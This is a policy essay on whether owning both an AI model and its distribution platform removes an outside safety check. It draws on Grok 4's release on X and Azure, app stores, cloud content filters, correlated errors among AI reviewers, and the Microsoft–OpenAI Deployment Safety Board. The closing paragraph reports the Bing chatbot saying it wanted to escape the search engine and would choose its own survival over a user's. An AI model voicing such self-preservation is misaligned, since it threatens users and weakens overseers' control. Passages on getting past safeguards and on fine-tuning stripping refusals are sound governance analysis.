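# Common Ownership of AI Models and Their Distribution Platforms as a Safety Governance Problem

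## Model developers, distribution platforms and outside checks

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, reaches the public through a service such as a chatbot app, a search engine, a social network, a phone's operating system, or a cloud marketplace where businesses pay for models by use. The model developer is the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves. The distribution platform is the service that carries the model to users, and deployment means making the model, or a new function of it, available there. A platform owner that is separate from the developer can refuse a model, delay it or insist on changes, but a company that owns both can deploy its model without another platform owner's agreement. How much this reduces safety depends on how separate owners use that power.

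Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 by both routes. xAI is also the parent company of the social network X, where users can ask Grok questions. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Musk replaced the running version the next day with Grok 4, an update xAI had planned before the incident. Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) that Grok 4 was available to users immediately.

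Microsoft, which rents out other companies' models to businesses through its marketplace Azure AI Foundry, moved more slowly. Its red team, staff who attack a system to find its faults, tested Grok 4 through July. Çıtak's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) relays The Verge's report that one source called some early results "very ugly", and that Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a few customers instead of a full launch. General sale began at the end of September, about twelve weeks after the X launch, judging by the date of Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Brings xAI's Grok 4 To Azure AI Foundry* (2025). In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft described a month of safety work with xAI and a content filter switched on by default. In its catalogue entry for buyers, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft rated the model "less aligned" than the others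 it had evaluated and offered on the same terms, and advised customers to run their own tests before using it.

Microsoft delayed Grok 4, added a filter and published an unflattering verdict, but it still sold the model. The delay protected only Microsoft's customers, since anyone could use Grok 4 directly from xAI during those twelve weeks. The two dates alone also cannot prove that separate ownership caused the caution. Business buyers expect more testing than social network users do, and earlier the same year Microsoft had rushed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 onto the same marketplace.

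### The supply chain

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, describe the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) and applications. Their example is ChatGPT, an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. For safety, it helps to add a fifth layer, the platforms through which people reach applications: phone operating systems and their app stores, search pages and social feeds.

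Distribution happens at two points in this chain. A cloud marketplace, such as Microsoft's, or the developer's own programming interface supplies the model to companies that build products on it. A platform such as X then supplies the application to the person using it. There can be more steps in between. For example, a model may go into a translation service, which another company then bundles into a larger product, as Foster (2025) notes in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*. Each step with its own owner adds another point where someone could refuse the model.

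When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run it themselves without a distribution platform. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that such use has no shared point of monitoring. Platform ownership matters only for models that people reach through a platform.

### Degrees of vertical integration

Vertical integration means that one owner controls successive stages of supply, here the model and its distribution platform. Gianfreda (2017) adds in the encyclopaedia entry *Vertical Integration* that internal dealings replace dealings with outsiders, and that integration is full if the firm holds all the shares in the other business and partial if it holds only some. Exclusive contracts are a looser alternative, which gives a scale of four steps: ordinary dealings with outsiders, exclusive contracts, partial integration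 and full integration.

| Degree | Arrangement | The platform's freedom to refuse a model |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | One owner holds both businesses | None apart from the owner's own wishes |
| Minority stake | The platform's owner holds some of the developer's shares, or the reverse | Intact in law, but a refusal can hurt the value of shares that the platform's owner holds |
| Exclusive contract | Separate owners; the developer supplies one platform only | Strong, since the developer has no second route, but costly to a platform that has built on the model |
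| Arm's-length sale | Separate owners; the platform carries rival models too | Cheap to use, though the developer can sell elsewhere |

Minority stakes are common. Ramzanali and Rajan list Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI. A company can also own one channel outright and sell through others at arm's length, as xAI did with Grok 4. It therefore makes more sense to assess integration by channel than by company.

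Gianfreda sets out an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart for why ownership matters more than a well-drafted contract. No contract can list every situation that may arise, so the owner decides in the situations it leaves out. Grossman and Hart called this the residual right of control. A contract between a developer and a platform might fix the price, the service level and a list of banned content, but it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that starts praising Hitler. If the platform has a separate owner, that owner decides whether to keep carrying the model, but the right passes to the developer if it buys the platform. Grossman and Hart were interested in investment (a party that loses control tends to invest less), but the same transfer of control worries people who think about safety.

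### Three tests of an outside check

An outside check is a party beyond the developer's control that can see a deployment, can stop or change it, and loses something of its own if the deployment goes wrong. Lawyers have long studied such parties as "gatekeepers." Kraakman (1986) started much of the debate by asking, in *Gatekeepers*, when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented. Financial gatekeepers, such as auditors and underwriters, show how a check fails when it meets only some of these conditions.

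An outside check can fail for lack of information. Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, cites an indictment against managers at Aurora Foods, who allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. The auditors could have withheld their signature but apparently had no idea that they should.

An outside check has more power when the company being checked depends on the checker. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor of its privacy practices, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, contrasts this with a large company that polices its suppliers and business partners, whose main sanction is to stop doing business with them, which can ruin them. A distribution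 platform with many users has similar power over a developer that has few other ways to reach those users.

An outside check is weak if the outsider has nothing to lose by failing. The classical argument is that gatekeepers depend on their reputations and will therefore protect them. Partnoy doubts that this is enough, because a rational gatekeeper weighs the fees it earns now by approving something bad against the reputation it may lose later, and often chooses the fees. Investment banks rarely paid damages for frauds they had missed, in part because the companies they vouched for had agreed to cover them. Partnoy proposed making gatekeepers liable for a fixed share of what the company had to pay, such as ten percent, even if they had been careful. ECGI's *Compliance Gatekeepers* gives a bleaker account of the consultants whom companies hire to check their compliance, in which managers are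 buying deniability and the consultants have strong reasons to go easy on a paying client.

Four examples show how differently real parties score.

An app store can reject or remove an app, but it mainly reviews the program that the user installs. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can replace it without sending the store anything new. Stores have an interest in policing apps, but they also earn money from the apps they carry. Law can strengthen their interest in policing. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how the FTC sued Amazon over purchases that children made inside other companies' games, and a court held Amazon accountable.

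The operator of a cloud marketplace sees far more. Google's cloud service runs its own classifier for suspected child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models, on top of Anthropic's filters. For certain designated models, it also keeps prompts and answers for sixty days, whatever the developer's own data policy. Ansari, who documents both practices, notes that the developer cannot turn off this second layer of filtering. Customers cannot adjust it or appeal against it either. The weak point is the operator's willingness to act on what it finds. Microsoft has continued to sell Grok models that do badly in Microsoft's own tests. In its catalogue entry for a later version, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, Microsoft called the model "less safe" than others on offer, required extra safeguards that it had only recommended for Grok 4, and conceded that these would probably not remove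 all the risks. The entry for a still newer version, *grok-4.6*, has no safety comparison, though Microsoft offers that model only as a preview.

An in-house safety team sees more than anyone else, but it can stop only what management lets it stop, and it shares its employer's interests. It therefore fails the definition, however good its people are. xAI's record is a small example. In May 2025, after Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and promised that no employee would be able to alter them again without review. Such a review guards against rogue employees but does little when the company itself wants the change. In July, Czopek reports, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and the Hitler posts followed.

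Regulators have legal force and no sales to protect, but they know only what they can find out or compel companies to disclose. A regulator that misses something loses public standing and perhaps some of its budget, which is a milder penalty than losing a customer. Regulators are also short of staff. *The New Gatekeepers* is largely about their solution, which is to order big companies to police smaller ones. This works only while the two companies are separate, because a company that polices one it owns is regulating itself.

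### Safety and competition

Common ownership raises a safety question about who can stop a harmful release. It also raises a competition question, which people tend to confuse with the first, about whether an integrated company will refuse rivals access to its platform or model, or give them worse service. Economists call either practice foreclosure.

Competition and outside checks on safety can easily exist without each other. If ten companies each had their own model and popular app, they would compete fiercely for users, but none would need an outsider's consent to release anything. A dominant app store that made no models and inspected every AI product strictly would be a strong check on safety but, quite possibly, a problem for competition.

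The confusion arises because both questions concern the same act, a refusal to deal. Ramzanali and Rajan, who focus on competition, accept that a model developer may properly slow down spammers or refuse to serve terrorists. But their main example is Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding tool, when reports appeared that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's executives said openly that they did not want to help a competitor, and Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. To outsiders, a refusal on safety grounds can look the same. Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 is open to the same suspicion, because Microsoft part-owns xAI's rival OpenAI and usually offers new OpenAI models on the day of their release. The published test results make safety the better explanation, but without them outsiders could not tell.

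Remedies can also conflict. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule, under which a model developer could not unreasonably favour its own products over those of its customers. If the same duty applied to distribution platforms, a carelessly drafted rule would remove the right to refuse that makes a platform useful as a check. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, worries about the right itself, because a company that decides what others may publish or use is governing them privately. The danger is greatest where people need the service, cannot easily leave it, cannot see how the company decides and have nowhere to appeal. A strict platform could meet all four conditions, and better safety review would not remove the objection.

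### The question and its two answers

There is a serious economic argument for one company owning both the model and the product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares separate companies with a merged one in a formal model. The merged company pays itself no licence fee, so it gains more from adapting the AI model to the product and puts more effort into doing so. But it is tied to its own model and cannot switch to a newcomer's that might be cheaper to adapt. The paper is about cost and effort, so it applies to safety only by analogy. The analogy is close, because adapting a model includes fitting its safeguards to the product, and a platform would use its freedom to switch as leverage against a developer whose model misbehaves.

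The main question, which evidence could settle, is whether harmful deployments reach more users, or last longer, when a model's developer also owns the platform that delivers it than when the platform has a separate owner. If they do, the next question is whether any other party passes the three tests in the platform's place. Evidence for the worry would be cases in which separate platforms refused, delayed or altered a release because of its risks, while a single owner let a similar release through. The worry would be weaker if separate platforms approve nearly everything, or if integrated companies catch as many faults and fix them faster. Industries in which governments once broke up integrated companies could provide further, less direct evidence.

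One view is that common ownership removes a party that could see the deployment, hold it back and lose money over it, and so allows harm that a separate platform would have prevented or reduced. The opposing view is that separate platforms seldom refuse anything that sells, while a single owner knows its model better and can fix it sooner, so common ownership reduces safety only slightly and may even improve it.

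## How much a second approval reduces unsafe releases

The two views disagree partly about how many unsafe releases a second reviewer stops and how many safe ones it stops along the way. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) provides an economic model of this problem. People who approve projects sometimes accept bad ones and sometimes reject good ones. The way an organisation arranges its reviewers changes which mistake it makes more often, even if the reviewers themselves are no better or worse.

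Sah and Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if two reviewers accept it in turn, with a polyarchy, where two firms review projects separately and a project rejected by one can still go ahead at the other. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is larger unless p is 0 or 1. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

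"The Architecture of Economic Systems" (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) is about planned and market economies, but a developer and a separately owned platform also form a hierarchy in the paper's sense, because a model needs both companies' approval to reach the platform's users. A company that owns both counts roughly as a single reviewer.

### An invented example

Suppose that developers have 1,000 releases ready and 100 of them are unsafe. Any reviewer passes 90% of the safe releases and 30% of the unsafe ones. (These figures are made up to keep the sums easy.)

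With one reviewer, 810 safe releases and 30 unsafe ones reach users, so 3.6% of what users receive is unsafe. If a second, equally good reviewer must also approve each release, and the two make mistakes independently, only 729 safe releases and 9 unsafe ones reach users, and the unsafe share drops to 1.2%. But the two reviewers together refuse 19% of safe releases instead of 10%.

The second reviewer blocks 21 more unsafe releases and 81 more safe ones, so adding one is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does nearly four times as much harm as a safe one does good. A model that helps people write malware is probably that harmful, but a chatbot that is occasionally rude may not be. Less harm is needed to justify the second review if a refusal only delays a release, as it did when Microsoft held back Grok 4 for about twelve weeks.

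The example assumes that the developer can use only one platform. If it can try several, the platforms together work like a polyarchy, since one approval is enough to release the model. The chance that an unsafe release passes the developer's own review and then at least one platform's review is 15% with two independent platforms and 25% with five, close to the 30% that the developer would let through alone. Each refusal still protects the users of the platform that made it, which is enough if the danger is bad advice to those users. If the danger is to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, one lenient platform can expose them to it even if all the others refuse the model.

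### When reviewers miss the same faults

Sah and Stiglitz assumed, in a footnote, that reviewers judge independently. Real reviewers tend to have correlated errors, meaning that they miss the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two reviewers both accept something false. It takes the chance of a coincidence, which is one reviewer's error rate times the other's, and adds a term that grows with the correlation r between their errors. For two reviewers who each pass 30% of unsafe releases, the chance that both pass one is:

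0.3 × 0.3 + r × √(0.3 × 0.7) × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.09 + 0.21r

The table applies this to the invented example and assumes the same correlation for safe releases.

| Correlation r | Unsafe releases that pass both reviewers (of 100) | Safe releases refused (of 900) | Unsafe share of what goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 171 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 151 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 131 | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 25 | 110 | 3.0% |
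| 1 | 30 | 90 | 3.6% |

At r = 1, the second review adds nothing because it always repeats the first verdict. Correlation reduces the second review's benefits and drawbacks in the same proportion here, so the four-to-one threshold does not change, but the review still takes the same effort.

In practice, r is hard to measure for developers and platforms because companies seldom publish the releases they turned down. The nearest evidence comes from AI models that check other models' work. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. For open models from different families, the hidden scores behind the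 votes had a correlation of about 0.6, which is equivalent to roughly 0.4 on the scale used here. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question several times, the correlation was close to 1, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote.

Separate ownership does not guarantee independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors also overlap more between models from the same developer. These findings count against an in-house second review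 that uses the company's own model as the judge. A platform that uses a different model does better, though its advantage may be shrinking.

Human reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard problems, so adding more of them helps little. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates that when twelve reviewers share most of their bias (a correlation of 0.9), averaging their judgments removes about as much of it as averaging 1.1 independent reviewers would. But reviewers can also disagree a lot. Arbuzov describes how NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice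 sent the same papers to two separate committees, whose scores had a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.59. About half the papers that one committee accepted were not accepted by the other.

A platform that only reviews the developer's benchmark results will have a high r, whoever owns it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI models that review code, argues that a second reviewer must differ from the first and check the work against something outside it, such as a written specification. For a platform, that could be its own content rules, its users' complaints and its own attempts to break the model. Treating overlapping tests as independent evidence is a serious mistake. In the calculations of *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), misjudging the correlation between a release gate's tests by a factor of two changed the outcome more than adding or removing one required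 test.

The reviewers' accuracy still matters more than how different they are from each other. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. In the invented example, the same drop in correlation would cut the unsafe releases that pass both reviewers from about 17 in 100 to 14. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but one reviewer passed 20% of unsafe releases instead of 30%, the number would fall to 13.

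A single owner may make up for the missing reviewer by approving fewer unsafe releases itself, if it knows its own model better than any outsider could. To match two independent reviewers, it would have to cut the share of unsafe releases it approves from 30% to 9%, but only to about 20% if the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### When reviewers rely on each other

A second reviewer can also make the first one careless. Suppose each is less careful because the other is there, and each now passes 55% of unsafe releases. If their errors are independent, both will pass about 30% of unsafe releases (0.55 × 0.55), the same share that one careful reviewer would pass alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will pass 43%, and users would be safer with one careful reviewer.

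The political scientist Scott Sagan made the general argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led the United States to add guards at its nuclear plants. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists three ways Sagan thought extra guards could make a plant less secure: a new guard might be working for the attackers, guards might leave the job to each other, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force, infiltration could make security worse overall. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the infiltration problem, but overconfidence did not reduce security by itself. In a reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn pointed out that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

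The evidence on shirking is better because researchers have tested it on people doing real checking tasks. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people who shared the job of watching an automated system made fewer checks than people who worked alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even with their members' findings combined, the teams did no better than one person. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as carefully as those working alone, and the team found more failures.

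Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check the same dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) reports that more than a hundred people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down.

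Reviewers can reasonably be somewhat less strict when a release needs two approvals. Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers should apply a lower standard in a hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve, than in a polyarchy, where any one reviewer can approve alone. In a hierarchy, the first reviewer knows that someone will check again, and the second sees only what the first has passed. Problems arise when each lowers its standard by more than the other's work justifies. For example, a platform may assume that the developer has tested for bioweapons risks, while the developer assumes that the platform's filter will catch whatever it missed.

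Companies can rely on each other in the same way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can spend less on safety because the specialist must make up the shortfall. The product can then be less safe than it would have been without regulation. Suitable standards for both companies avoid this. So a duty on platforms to review models could backfire if developers have no duty of their own.

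### Paying for approval

In the cases so far, both reviewers want to stop unsafe releases and fail only through error or laziness. But reviewers often know that a release is risky and have to decide whether it is worth the risk.

In a hypothetical example, a risky release would bring the developer a net gain of 5 and the platform a loss of 2 from complaints, lost users and bad press. A separately owned platform would refuse the release, but a company that owns both businesses would go ahead because it would gain 3 overall.

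Suppose the developer pays the platform 3 to carry the model. The developer still gains 2 and the platform now gains 1, so the platform no longer refuses. Any payment between 2 and 5 would work. This is a version of an argument usually credited to the economist Ronald Coase: if two parties can bargain easily, they will do whatever is best for them jointly, whoever starts out with the right to decide. If the platform stood to lose 7 instead of 2, no payment would help, but a single owner would also refuse. So if bargaining is free and easy, separate owners release the same models as a single owner.

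Separation can matter because bargaining is not that easy in practice. The two sides may disagree about the risk, or have no time to negotiate over a release planned for next week. A payment for accepting a known danger would also look terrible in court. Open payments of this kind are therefore probably rare.

Revenue shares can have the same effect without anyone having to mention the risk. If the platform takes 30% of the developer's gain of 5, it receives 1.5, which does not cover its loss of 2, so it still refuses. Above 40%, it accepts. An equity stake works the same way, because a platform owner that holds 40% of the developer's shares gets 40% of the gain. The two can also be combined. A 30% revenue share leaves the developer with 3.5, and if the platform's owner also holds 15% of the developer, it gets another 0.525, which brings the total just above 2. The companies may have agreed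 to these arrangements years before for reasons unrelated to safety, such as sharing profits or financing the developer's computing costs.

Financial incentives can also work in the opposite direction. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when something goes wrong. The developer benefits from a safer model only through the fees the firms agree to pay. Because those fees do not reflect the full value of the improvement, it may invest too little in safety. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, because they are competing with each other. Separation may therefore make the developer less careful and its customers more careful, but Tsoy's analysis does not show which effect is larger for a platform that mainly distributes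 the product.

None of these sums includes harm to anyone else. Tsoy counts accidents only when they cost the companies reputation or penalties, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Suppose the release in the example with 5 and −2 also does 10 worth of damage to people who are not customers of either company. The total is then −7, so the release is clearly a bad idea, but a single owner still goes ahead with it, and so do two companies that can make a deal. A separate platform that cannot be paid refuses the release, but only because the platform itself loses 2. If it lost nothing, it would approve the release however bad the damage to others. If the law made either company pay for more than 3 of the 10, the release would no longer be profitable under any ownership.

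### When a separate distributor adds safety

A separate distributor is worth having if it runs its own tests, looks for problems the developer did not look for, and is about as good at finding problems as the developer is. It must face consequences for problems it misses, even when the developer missed them too, or it will come to rely on the developer's review. Either the developer must have no other quick way to reach the same users, or the harm must fall mainly on the people the platform serves. The platform's total earnings from the developer, through revenue shares and shareholdings, must also be less than it stands to lose from an unsafe release.

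Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. A platform that had excellent testers but received 45% of the gain would find the danger in the example above and release the model anyway. Contracts can help with some of this. The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI is an attempt to establish shared review by contract, but a right to review a release does not change who profits from it.

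The hardest condition to meet is probably that the platform should lose most when the public loses most. A platform loses advertisers within days when a chatbot it distributes insults people in public, but it may lose nothing when a chatbot quietly helps a fraudster, because the victim never learns which model wrote the message. A separate owner can therefore be a decent check on visible, embarrassing failures but does almost nothing to prevent hidden ones.

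## How separately owned companies check each other's deployments

When a platform and a developer are separately owned, each can check the other. Platforms sometimes refuse a developer's model or add their own safeguards to it, and developers sometimes stop supplying companies that misuse their models. But Microsoft reportedly bypassed the most ambitious such arrangement, a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, about a year after the two companies set it up.

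### App stores

Apple and Google review an app before it appears in their stores and again when its maker submits a new version. They can reject the app, and if a problem emerges later they can remove it or close the maker's account. These are strong sanctions, because most phone owners install apps only from the store that came with the phone. But the reviews can miss changes to an AI app's model, because the maker can usually replace the model between submissions.

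In January 2026, an investigation found dozens of "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, in Apple's and Google's stores. In a letter published by his office, US senator Jon Ossoff cites that investigation and asks Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, what the company does about such apps (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Other companies made the apps, so separate ownership did not keep them out, even though they should be easy to catch because a reviewer needs no special knowledge to see what is wrong with them.

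Part of the explanation may be that undressing people is one function among many in what looks like a photo editor, so a reviewer who tries the app briefly can miss it. Stores also have weak incentives to catch these apps, because they take a commission on much of what users spend, while the person in the fake picture is often not a user and will seldom know which app produced it. In a survey by the child-protection group Thorn, which Ossoff cites, 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake image as a minor. This harm affects stores mainly through bad publicity, which comes after the damage, as when campaigners pressed Apple and Google in January 2026 to remove X and Grok.

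The public sees the nudify apps that got through review but not the ones that reviewers rejected, so it is hard to say how badly the stores are doing. Ossoff asked how many people Apple employs to find such apps, how many user reports it received in the past year, how many apps it found on its own, and what it did about them. Without those figures, the public can't distinguish a store that stops thousands of nudify apps and misses a few dozen from one that hardly tries to stop them.

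The letter also covers websites that let visitors log in with their Apple accounts. Apple could withdraw that login from a site, so its power to refuse extends a little beyond the apps it reviews. But the site could switch to another login and would lose much less than an app that Apple removes.

### Cloud marketplaces

The operator of a cloud marketplace runs the model on its own machines, so it can check every request instead of an occasional new version. Microsoft's (2023) statement for the UK AI Safety Summit describes a content filter that uses separate AI models to screen the customer's prompt and the main model's answer, and can hold back whatever they flag. Microsoft applied the filter to the OpenAI models it sells. It also turned the filter on by default for Meta's Llama 2, two years before it did the same for Grok 4. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, so anyone could run the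 model elsewhere without Microsoft's filter.

Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Ansari finds that this can remove the safeguards the developer built into the model, such as refusals, while controls the platform runs outside it, such as filters, can persist. The two sets of safeguards therefore fail for different reasons, which is when a second reviewer is most useful.

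According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), only approved customers may fully reconfigure the filters on OpenAI's models. Microsoft similarly restricts its facial recognition and custom synthetic voices. It may ask customers to register their intended use and later confirm that the information is still accurate. Its business contracts also include a code of conduct that requires human oversight and access controls and forbids uses that harm people.

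Someone who uses one company's model through another company's cloud is subject to both companies' rules. Google, for example, keeps a sixty-day record of prompts and answers. An answer must pass both companies' filters, so a harmless request has two chances of being refused. Users also lose some privacy because a second company holds a record of what they wrote.

Knowing who is behind a request is harder. Ansari discusses proposals that would make cloud companies verify their customers, as banks do, and keep records for regulators. This is practical for training runs, where a few large customers commit to long jobs. But people who use a model send huge numbers of small requests, often through automated programs, and an attacker can spread requests over many accounts so that none looks suspicious.

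Microsoft has acted firmly against some misuse. Its 2025 report describes an international group that collected customers' login details from public websites, broke into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft cut the group off, strengthened its safeguards, named four of the main developers in a court complaint and seized a website under a court order. This is good evidence that a cloud operator can detect and stop misuse. But Microsoft had nothing to gain from people misusing its customers' accounts, so the case shows little about what it would give up for safety. Grok was a harder test, and there Microsoft added filters and warnings and went on selling the model.

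Stricter safeguards on one service can also push misuse to another. Microsoft reported that attackers often exploit differences between AI products' safety systems.

Platforms are more careful when they put another company's model into their own product. When Microsoft relaunched its Copilot assistant in October 2024, it added a voice feature that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft's testers and outside testers attacked both the underlying model and the finished product, with and without extra safeguards. One risk they found was that the system might imitate a real person's voice, so before launch the product team built a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices offered to users.

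The difference from the marketplace probably comes from whose name is on the product. If Copilot had started speaking in a stranger's voice, the headlines would have been about Microsoft, whereas most people will blame a customer's app if it does so with a model from Microsoft's marketplace.

### Developers and their customers

Developers set rules for the companies that build on their models. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) describes safety teams that write its usage policies, monitor how people use its models and how the models behave in live products, and enforce the policies when necessary. These teams pass what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development. A developer can notice the same way of misusing a model in hundreds of products, while a platform can notice it in several developers' models, so each has information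 the other lacks.

How much the developer sees, and what it can do, depends largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers, through its programming interface | Requests and answers, but little of the product around them | Cut off the customer at once |
| A cloud marketplace | What the cloud operator agrees to pass on | Ask the operator to act, or withdraw the model from the marketplace |
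| The deployer's own servers, under a licence | What the deployer agrees to pass on | Object, and rely on the contract |
| Anywhere, from published weights | Nothing | Almost nothing |

Even a contract that promises information depends on the deployer's honesty. Ansari treats deployers as possible adversaries because they can lie about which model they are running or tamper with the evidence they supply. Ansari rates twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on running models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the users have no more than moderate skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

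Cutting off access works best against small customers. A start-up that has built its product on one model can lose much of the product overnight, as Windsurf found when Anthropic cut it off for commercial reasons, while the developer loses very little revenue. A large customer can afford to switch suppliers, and losing it would cost the developer much more revenue. Developers therefore have the least power over the companies whose deployments reach the most people. Microsoft was an extreme case for OpenAI in the early 2020s because it was a customer, an investor and the supplier of the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

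### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a formal review process in 2021, with a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine the most capable models. According to Microsoft's 2023 statement, the companies agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a further product. Reviewers explored what the model could do, and staff documented in detail how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product on its own. By October 2023, the companies had used the joint process for several models, including GPT-4.

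Few outsiders see as much about an unreleased model as the board did. But both companies' representatives judged the same files, which the companies' own teams had written, so they were likely to miss the same things. The board's power to stop a release was also doubtful, because Microsoft's description of the process covers when a review was due but not what would happen if a company released a model without one.

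Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India in 2022, before the model's release and without clearance from its joint board with OpenAI, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their account. The test ran through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and users did not know that they were trying GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

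A test on live users should count as a deployment, since the users face the same risks whatever the company calls it. But a product team might easily think of a test as something that comes before the release that needs approval. If the board's rules allowed that reading, it was a serious gap, because search engines and social networks introduce almost everything through small trials.

Accounts of who knew about the test are hard to reconcile. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time, but OpenAI had advised against it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, instead faults OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not telling the company's directors. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of the test informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton,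 a researcher, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored."

OpenAI's directors also got a wrong account of what the joint board had decided. In winter 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found out that it had approved only one. This is some evidence that the joint board did not approve everything put before it, but a refusal has little effect if the people who could enforce it are told that the board approved the request.

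The pattern recurred when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down because a version without enough training could give users strange answers. Microsoft launched anyway, at first to a limited number of people. Within days, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine. It told another user that it would probably choose its own survival over theirs.

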